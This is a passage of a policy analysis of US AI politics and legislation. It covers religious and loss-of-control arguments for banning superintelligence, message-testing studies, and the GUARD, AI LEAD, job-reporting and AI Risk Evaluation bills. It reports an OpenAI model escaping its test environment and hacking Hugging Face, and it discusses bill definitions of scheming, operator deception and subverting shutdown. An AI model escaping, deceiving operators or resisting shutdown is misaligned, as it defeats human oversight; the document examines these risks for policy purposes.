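The last step holds only if both governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would have a strong incentive to build it in secret. The appeal to national loyalty therefore supports a ban only when the speaker adds this premise from the safety advocates.

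### If somebody proved a superintelligence safe

Allen considers it wrong to make something greater than the human mind, even if it obeys people. If a laboratory built a machine that outperformed people at every cognitive task, and independent experts accepted a proof that it obeyed its operators and shut down on command, he would object just as strongly. An advocate whose only objection was loss of control would then have no reason to forbid the machine, though he might still worry about who gave it orders.

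Other religious critics might hesitate to accept an obedient machine. Steinhauser holds that nothing should supersede humans, and believers could disagree about whether such a machine supersedes the people it obeys. Bovard would presumably ask whether people were using it as a tool or as a substitute for human relationships and skill.

The arguments also diverge in cases that have nothing to do with superintelligence:

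| Hypothetical system | Argument from loss of control | Argument from God's image |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence that nobody can reliably stop | Forbid | Forbid |
| A superintelligence with an accepted proof of safety | Permit | Forbid, on Allen's version |
| A weaker system that escapes its operators and breaks into computers | Restrict | No particular objection |
| A companion chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended | No particular objection | Restrict, on Bovard's version |

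The two arguments differ on how long a ban should last. Under the control argument, a ban should last only until someone can build a superintelligence that humans can control. Humans in Control, a cross-party group founded in January 2026, called in its announcement for an international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control", which would not cover a controllable superintelligence. Allen's argument sets no such condition, so it implies a permanent ban.

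A legislator drafting a ban would have to choose between a conditional ban and a permanent one. A conditional ban needs a standard of proof and an institution to judge whether a developer has met it. It also gives governments a reason to fund safety research, because the ban could end only if that research succeeded. A permanent ban needs neither the standard nor the institution, and its supporters might oppose safety research because success would remove the main practical obstacle to building the banned system. Miller has little faith in this research and calls much of it "safety-washing" by companies that keep improving their systems.

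The difference matters little while nobody can offer a convincing proof. If Soares is right that there are no second attempts, the standard would have to be extremely high, and a conditional ban could last for decades. The dispute would surface sooner if a company announced that it had solved the problem, because safety advocates would have to examine the evidence, while Allen could reject it without doing so. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, leave room for both positions, because religious voters could withhold their support even after scientists were satisfied.

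Some safety advocates might still prefer a permanent ban. Miller told NatCon that conservatives should call superintelligence "world-historically evil" and ostracise its builders. One commenter on his post on the forum LessWrong defended the word "evil", arguing that a culture that refuses to do evil is harder to persuade than one that weighs an estimated risk against estimated benefits. That resistance is an advantage, since a conditional ban gives companies a reason to argue that they have met the condition. Another commenter objected that the priority should be an accurate understanding of the risks, which requires people to tell real ones from false ones. Stigma makes that harder, and a safety advocate who relied on it might be unable to persuade allies to lift the ban if a safe system did appear.

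### What Miller says worked and failed

Miller reported that extinction was a poor way to open. When he raised it, many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" and thought the risk too speculative or too distant, so he spent most of the talk on education, work, marriage and religion. He judged the talk "pretty successful" based on the questions afterwards, the interest from conservative media and his conversations over three days. His account gives his own impressions and does not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

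This is weak evidence of persuasion, because people who approach a speaker after a talk are usually the interested ones. Many other NatCon speakers were also suspicious of the AI industry, so Miller may have been giving arguments to people who already agreed with him. His report about extinction is more credible, because it runs against his own belief that extinction is well over 50% likely.

In a reply on LessWrong, Kaj Sotala welcomed the plan to reach conservatives but thought Miller had carried it out badly. Miller had listed "rationalists", a community that includes many AI safety researchers, among the people who want to replace religion with a machine god. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the experts who had done the most work on the problem. He also asked what would stop liberals from concluding that AI must be good if conservatives called it a leftist project. Miller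 replied that advocates should fit the argument to the audience, stressing the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage to conservatives and economic inequality to liberals. That may work when each audience hears only the argument meant for it, but anyone can read the text of his talk online.

A speaker's sincerity matters too. In *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes*, a collection of Miller's short posts and the replies to them, a reader noted that he had spoken of a "prayer" for AI developers on a conservative channel, and warned that viewers might think he had deceived them if they later learned he was not a Christian. Miller answered that an agnostic facing extinction may pray, and that the conservative right already regards him as an insider.

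Opponents have also used Miller's argument about loyalty against his own side. In 2026 he complained that Trump, Sacks and the Department of War were running a campaign with the motto "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and that thousands of conservative influencers had taken it up. He thinks some of them, such as Ben Shapiro and Dave Rubin, know little about effective altruism and could be persuaded to reconsider.

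### What message tests found

Researchers have run a few controlled tests of such arguments. In one, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

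Among the messages tested, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst with most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That suggests many conservatives will listen to a warning about catastrophe if it resembles a familiar security threat, and such a warning supports testing frontier models before release. Respondents had to choose between messages, so the results rank the messages but don't show whether any of them would move someone to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial that produced a similar ranking. Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026, and extinction was the least mobilising frame, with 14 points out of 100. British adults may differ from American Republicans.

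In the most direct test on conservatives, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. The first script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

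For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the story with a "sizable persuasive effect", but the firm also changed other parts of the script. For example, it acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber. The effect of the story therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the other changes, and focus groups are too small to represent conservatives in general. The result does fit the populist distrust of technology executives, since people who think executives are selling something are unlikely to take their word as good evidence.

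Conservatives in these groups grudgingly accepted regulation and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". None of the six measures the firm tested was a ban. They included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", and participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. These views are compatible with the loss-of-control argument.

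In a survey for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Lyman Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI should "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. These figures cover all voters, not just populist conservatives, and the quotations differ in subject and tone, so the results cannot isolate the appeal of a religious argument.

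In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent considered one hypothetical candidate, with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his voters said they were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who backed preemption. In blue and purple states, backing preemption did not hurt Republican candidates. Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll question, but Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against preemption.

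None of these tests directly measured how Republicans respond to the argument that humans are made in God's image. Engagious came nearest with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. The only message from a religious figure is Pope Leo's statement, in which he asks developers to build systems that show reverence for life but does not ask them to stop building.

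## Bills on children, liability and jobs

Jobs and children, the subjects that did best in the message tests, were already before Congress. In the autumn of 2025, Hawley sponsored three bills with Democrats on current harms from AI. The GUARD Act would keep minors off companion chatbots, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies under product liability law, and another bill would make employers report how many jobs they cut because of AI. Only the GUARD Act has cleared a committee.

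Trippenbach and colleagues argued that laws prompted by present harms could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A more ambitious version of their argument is that senators who cooperate on protecting children will go on to cooperate on frontier models, but few have so far. Of the seven Republicans who have sponsored the GUARD Act, only Hawley and Blackburn have also sponsored Hawley's frontier bill.

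### Two lawsuits and a hearing

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, maker of the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after the death of her teenage son. Matthew and Maria Raine brought a similar case against OpenAI in California in August 2025. Both families argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users of its dangers, and neither made any claim about catastrophic risk.

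The law was unclear on whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and Character Technologies argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that reasoning. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm.

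On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the full committee's senior Democrat, previewed the AI LEAD Act at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. He and Hawley introduced it on 29 September. The GUARD Act followed on 28 October, at a press conference that parents attended, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The parents gave senators of both parties an identifiable victim, product and company, which advocates who warn about loss of control cannot yet do.

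### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would ban anyone under 18 from using an AI companion. Anyone who offers a companion to the public would have to require user accounts, verify each user's age and block minors. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and providers would have to freeze existing accounts that day until their owners proved their age.

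Every chatbot open to the public would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none could pose as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. It would also be a crime for a company to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it engaged minors in sexual conduct or induced them to harm themselves or others.

The bill changed a good deal on its way through committee. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints the original text alongside the replacement:

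| | As introduced, October 2025 | As approved in committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must open an account and prove their age | Users of any chatbot | Users of companions only |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| What the criminal offences cover | Designing, developing or offering a harmful chatbot | Offering one to the public |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
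| Attorney general's power to make rules | Any rules needed to carry out the act | Only requirements the act expressly authorises |

The narrower age checks make the definition of a companion much more important. The committee's version defines it as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI clearly fits. A court could decide either way on ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, because it does not pose as a character but many people confide in it. The criminal offences would cover ChatGPT regardless.

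The US attorney general could sue for penalties, restitution and court orders, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. Parents would get no right to sue. States could keep any law that protects users at least as well.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents in the room. Hawley described a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" and wants John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to hold a floor vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Katie Britt of Alabama, another lead sponsor, asked the leaders of both parties for one too, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

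The bill probably has the votes to end a filibuster. If every Democrat agrees, it needs 13 Republicans, and it appears to have at least 14. All 12 Republicans on the committee voted for it, and James Lankford of Oklahoma and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who sit on other committees, are cosponsors. Some of this support may not be firm, since Cruz is among the 12 and has sponsored a weaker rival bill. The greater difficulty is getting floor time, which Thune controls.

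The House is a further obstacle. It passed its own package on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The GUARD Act's latest recorded step was being placed on the Senate calendar on 11 May. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die.

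### Speech, identity checks and parents

Much of the opposition to the GUARD Act is about age verification. A company cannot identify children without checking everyone, so adults would have to prove their age to use a legal product. Roll Call reported the argument that such laws violate the First Amendment by limiting all users' access to speech. It also quoted Amy Bos of the technology trade group NetChoice, who said companies would have to store identity documents in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals to exploit". Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's wording was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

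The committee's changes address part of this. Most chatbot users would no longer need to prove their age, and companies could rely on age information already held by a bank, app store or phone's operating system. Companies would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, delete it when no longer needed and never share or sell it. These rules reduce the risk of a breach but cannot remove it, because someone must still hold the documents.

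The sponsors also wrote the bill with a court challenge in mind. Its findings describe the protection of children from companions as "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use to decide whether a restriction on speech is justified. Such a restriction must usually also be narrow, so the bill's smaller scope helps too. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. Supporters can cite that ruling, but the court might not extend it to conversations with companions, most of which are not pornographic.

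The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, objects to the ban itself. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that parents should decide, and that a single rule ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, ITIF analyst Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Relying on parents works only if they know what their child is using.

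The rival bill from Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, is closer to ITIF's position. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that it would restrict chatbots only for children under 13, without requiring age verification. Companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents read chat logs and set time limits. The bill would also override conflicting state laws, but states could still protect children under 13. The GUARD Act would preserve stronger state laws, which safety advocates who fought the moratorium would welcome. ITIF objects that companies would still face a patchwork of rules, and Ambrose says states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills.

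### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would declare AI systems to be products and create a right to sue over them in federal court. Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" The bill would apply to almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, regardless of the size of the system or the company. It would cover harm to people of any age, including physical injury, damaged property, financial loss and severe emotional distress.

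A claimant could win against a developer in four ways:

- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm. The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.
- The developer failed to give adequate warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer would be liable here even if it had taken all possible care.

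These rules would settle some of the questions in the two lawsuits. Claimants would not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. A developer could not escape liability by pointing to misuse that it should have foreseen, or use its terms of service to waive users' rights. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. They would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, not counting any time when the victim was under 18.

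The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. That would help families who had not yet sued, though not the Raines, who already had. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this reach raises "potential due process and fairness concerns". Companies would face liability for choices they made before Congress had set the standard. The sponsors might answer that product liability is an old idea and that developers could have expected courts to apply it to AI, as the Florida court had begun to do.

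Small firms have reason to worry, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who produces or substantially modifies an AI system. The main protection is for deployers, the businesses that use somebody else's AI. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from a case if the deployer had neither misused nor substantially changed the system and the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer could be liable instead. A small company that builds its service on a free model from an obscure foreign laboratory would therefore take on a serious risk. To reduce that risk, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent who can receive legal papers.

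In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors reply to critics that the bill creates incentives and does not tell companies which steps to take. Their findings add that unpredictable liability already hurts small businesses, so a single federal standard would make costs easier to foresee. This benefit would be limited because states could still enact stronger protections.

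Of the three bills, this one offers the most to people worried about loss of control. It defines a product's design to include the choice of training data, the testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody had intended its system to deceive users or break into a computer. If Congress later passed safety rules for frontier models, breaking them would automatically make a product defective with respect to the risks those rules addressed, and private claimants could enforce the rules through liability suits.

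The bill would do less about a system that escaped before release. Claims over defective design depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", so they would be hard to bring over the OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and after the worst outcomes there may be nobody left to sue. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, but damages beyond what the company is worth add no further incentive. Liability can therefore supplement testing before release but can't replace it.

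The AI LEAD Act has made no recorded progress since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction. By August 2026, PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, an entry in an online legislative tracker, listed four sponsors, Durbin, Hawley, the Democrat Peter Welch of Vermont and the independent Angus King of Maine. BillTrack50, another tracker, had counted five in June, so there may be one more. Hawley has since proposed liability for AI agents as well.

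### The job-reporting bill

Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in the U.S. Senate on 5 November 2025. The bill would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Each would report how many people it had laid off, how many it had hired, how many vacancies it had left unfilled and how many workers it was retraining, in each case substantially because of AI. The department would publish the figures each quarter and analyse their net effect twice a year.

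The bill is more lenient toward small firms than the other two. Private companies would be exempt at first. The department would have 180 days to decide which of them to include, based on factors such as workforce and revenue. It would have to scale the requirements to a company's size and protect its confidential data.

The bill's weak point is enforcement, because it sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. It also doesn't define "substantially due" to AI. A company that fears bad publicity could blame layoffs on weak demand, while one that wants to impress investors could credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. The totals would be most useful for showing trends within an industry, if companies' reporting habits stayed the same.

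In a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley justified the bill by citing a forecast, which he attributed to experts, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a very similar forecast that May. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI as a source of American competitiveness. In April 2026, Steven Horsford, a Democrat from Nevada, drew up a House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). The Senate bill's latest recorded step is its referral to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions.

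### What safety groups could gain

A safety group might support these bills because it thinks they are good laws. The GUARD Act would then be the natural priority, because it addresses the gravest current harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose agenda includes current harms, can make this case more easily than a group that works only on extinction risk.

A group looking for a legal precedent would put the AI LEAD Act first. Carson's warning to senators about Section 230 fits this aim, because a liability law would settle who pays for AI's harms before the industry could win the protection that internet platforms have. The job-reporting bill would set a smaller precedent by requiring companies to report regularly to the government on what AI is doing. A requirement to report dangerous incidents would rest on the same principle. The figures might also give early warning that AI systems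 were becoming able to replace people in many occupations.

The remaining reason is trust. If an advocate helps Hawley on chatbots, he may be more willing to listen to them later on frontier models. This benefit is the hardest to measure, and staff time and political favours used on an age limit are unavailable for anything else. The benefit also depends on the ally's interest in AI extending beyond the first bill.

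### From children to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues hoped concern about chatbots would lead to broader measures, but company liability is the only one of those measures in the three bills. Careless testing could count against a developer in a lawsuit under the AI LEAD Act, though none of the bills requires testing before release.

The GUARD Act moved further from frontier AI regulation in committee. The committee removed the offences of designing and developing a harmful chatbot. It also added a provision barring the attorney general from using the act to regulate "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond the act's own obligations and offences. These limits probably made the unanimous vote easier. They also mean that officials could not later use the act to address loss of control, so advocates would need a separate act of Congress.

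Comparing the sponsor lists with that of Hawley's frontier bill is a more direct test of whether senators' concern about one subject extends to the other. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for federal testing. LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, still listed two cosponsors in June 2026. PRIA names them as the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who joined at the start, and Blackburn, who joined on 19 March 2026.

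| Bill | Republican sponsors | Democratic and independent sponsors | Republicans also on the frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (May 2026) | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| AI LEAD Act (August 2026) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Job-reporting bill (at introduction) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier bill (June 2026) | 2 | 1 | – |

The seven Republicans on the GUARD Act are Hawley, Britt, Blackburn, Lankford, Ricketts, Mike Lee of Utah and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. Hawley wrote both this bill and the one on frontier models. Of the other six Republicans, one also joined the frontier bill, as did only one of the GUARD Act's 13 Democrats, Blumenthal. The low number of Democrats suggests that Republican loyalty to Trump does not fully explain why so few senators backed both bills. Senators may regard the subjects as unrelated, or Hawley may have spent less effort recruiting for the frontier bill.

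The order of events also counts against the idea that concern about children's safety led Hawley to take up catastrophic risk. He introduced the frontier bill a month before the GUARD Act, and he and Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced models in 2023. The idea fits Blackburn better. She and Blumenthal had worked together since 2022 on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media, and she signed on to the frontier bill four years later. But she had also fought the moratorium in the meantime, and a general distrust of technology companies would explain all three positions.

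Cosponsorship is an imperfect measure, because it commits a senator to little and many senators vote for bills they never sponsored. The comparison would miss a Republican who became more open to frontier rules after the parents' testimony but was waiting for a better bill or a signal from the White House. Still, supporters of the frontier bill would need 13 Republican votes to end a filibuster, and two Republicans have put their names to it.

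Concern for children can weaken opposition to preemption. Blackburn dropped her 2025 deal with Cruz only after critics showed that its exemptions were faulty, and better-drafted exemptions might have kept her vote. The moratorium would then have left state child-protection laws in force but suspended any state rules on frontier models, which no Senate Republican defended as strongly.

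## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, comes closer to what safety advocates want than Hawley's bills on children, liability and jobs. It would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing programme, and officials to draft options for dealing with superintelligence. The bill would give the government no power to stop a model that did badly in the tests, although some press accounts described an approval system.

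### What developers would have to do

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can count the operations before anyone has tested the model. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems above 10^25 operations, and that the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used a threshold of 10^26.

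A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The definition would also cover a start-up that downloads a very large free model and heavily retrains it for its own customers.

These developers would have to join a programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work. They would also have to give the energy secretary, on request, anything needed for the programme. That could include the system's code, its training data, details of how the developer built it, and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can run a copy of the model, so companies guard them closely. The bill has no rules on how the department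 should store them. Hawley's job-reporting bill, which came five weeks later, does require the Labor Department to protect companies' confidential data.

A developer that had not met both duties could not release a covered system, sell it or give anyone outside the company access to it. The ban would include free releases of open models. The fine for breaking any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

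The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers and would have to use jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Outside experts would assess systems independently where feasible, and each developer would receive a report on its own system. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

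This timetable leaves 270 days between the deadline for opening the programme and the deadline for the plan, which is supposed to draw on the test results. The department would also have to find the money itself, because the bill provides no new funding, according to *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation.

The bill sets no separate date for the developers' duties, so they would apparently apply as soon as it became law, up to 90 days before the programme existed. Read literally, the bill would bar every new covered model until the department had set up the programme. A court would probably reject that reading, and the sponsors could avoid the problem by adding a delay like the GUARD Act's 180 days.

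### No power to refuse a release

Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a ban on consumer deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria", with fines for each day it operates "without government clearance". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly says that developers would have to submit information about their models for "testing and approval" before deployment.

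The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step. It bans deployment only until the developer has taken part in the programme and supplied what the secretary requested. Test results go into the developer's report and the advice to Congress, but a bad result has no legal effect on release. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* correctly reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

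| What the developer does | Could it release the model? |
|---|---|
| Joins and supplies everything, and the model does well in tests | Yes |
| Joins and supplies everything, but testers find that the model deceives its operators | Yes |
| Joins but refuses a request for the weights | No, and it faces the daily fine |
| Never joins, but uses the model only inside the company | The release ban does not apply, but the fine for not joining does |
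| Trains the model with 10^26 operations or fewer | Yes, without joining |

The misreading is understandable, since the relevant subsection is headed "Prohibition on Deployment" and the testing provisions come straight after it. Dean Ball, then at a technology think tank, went further and called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The text creates no such veto, but a determined energy secretary could come close to one by repeatedly requesting materials to delay a release. A developer is in breach until it has supplied the materials requested, and the bill sets no limit on the number of requests, no deadline for the department to finish its work and no procedure for appeal. The developer's main defence would be to argue in court that the materials were not "necessary to carry out the program".

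The bill also leaves unclear what "participate" means. It requires the programme to "offer" testing, but does not state that a developer must accept it or that testing must finish before release. A developer might claim to have participated by registering and answering letters. The department would presumably insist on access for its testers, and a judge would have to decide whether the developer had participated.

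A power to block releases would need a standard for judging models, a deadline for decisions and a way to challenge them. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing proposal moved toward such a power, but their 2025 bill, S. 2938, is milder. Senate negotiators returned to the idea of blocking releases in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, while S. 2938 has no preemption clause.

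### Scheming and lost jobs in one definition

The programme's central task is to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The U.S. Senate's text defines the term broadly enough to include the concerns of both partners:

| Type of incident | Who worries about it most |
|---|---|
| A loss-of-control scenario | Safety advocates |
| Scheming, meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators | Safety advocates |
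| A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets | Populists |
| A risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use AI as a weapon | Both |
| A threat to critical infrastructure | Both |

An attempt at any of these counts as well.

In public, the sponsors stressed the bill's populist concerns. In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley insists that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal mentions infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither senator's statement refers to loss of control or superintelligence, though the memo they gave Axios mentions loss of control and weapons. Safety advocates and populists could therefore each see the bill as their own, and a populist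 who had read only the press release might not know that much of the bill concerns machines escaping human control.

The two halves differ in how well a laboratory could test them. Testers can stage a situation in which a model has a reason to deceive its operators and count how often it does. They have no similar test for whether a model will damage the labour market, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it over several years. Figures from the job-reporting bill would help more than any experiment at the Department of Energy. The labour clause also joins its three harms with "and", so on a strict reading, a system that destroyed jobs would not qualify unless it also eroded civil liberties and competition.

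Safety advocates might find the definition of loss of control too broad. It covers what they fear, a system that subverts shutdown or pursues goals its designers did not intend, but also any system that breaks an operator's rule or works beyond its intended scope. A bank's chatbot that wrote a poem would arguably qualify, although its operators could easily correct it. If every small lapse counts, the likelihood of an incident is close to 100% for any model, and the figure gives Congress no useful information. The department could fix this by grading incidents by severity, but the bill does not require it to.

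### Options for superintelligence

The bill would also commit the government to planning for superintelligence, which few bills in Congress had mentioned. It defines superintelligence as a system that can work alone for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and potentially has the capacity to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that somebody could easily modify to meet all three conditions also counts.

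This definition sets a lower bar than the usual one, because matching people at most tasks is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence. It would make officials start planning earlier, which suits safety advocates, who doubt there will be time to plan once a system is better than people at everything.

The programme would assess for Congress whether AI systems could reach this level, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalisation is an unusual option for a Republican senator's bill to include, but officials could only propose it, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

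The plan due within 360 days would also have to include more ordinary proposals. The secretary would recommend standards, certification and licensing, outline automatic monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, and suggest whether a new agency was needed. Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted licences in 2023, and this time the recommendation would be backed by test data.

### Which Claude models would escape

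The testing can teach officials little about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. These models therefore fall below the bill's threshold even when all stages of training are counted.

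A developer with only such models would owe the government nothing under S. 2938. It would not have to join the programme or answer requests, and it could release its models as it liked. Anthropic itself would probably still have to join, because it may have larger models too. In a reply on LessWrong, a commenter using the name Vladimir_Nesov guessed where some of the models fall:

| Claude models | Guess about training | Would the bill cover them? |
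|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably under 10^26 | No |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly under | Uncertain |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably over | Yes |
| Mythos and Fable | Possibly over | Probably |

If these guesses by an outsider are right, the bill would still cover Anthropic's strongest public models at the end of 2026 but miss several that were among the best in the world when released. Anthropic's disclosure does not show how much computing power OpenAI, Google or other developers use.

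The gap would widen if developers kept finding ways to do more with less computing. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halved each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations when the act passed would take 1.5 × 10^26 a year later and 0.75 × 10^26 a year after that. From then on, a developer could build an equally capable model without joining the programme. Over the programme's seven years, the number of operations needed would fall by a factor of 2^7, or 128. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady improvement would have the same effect, more slowly or more quickly.

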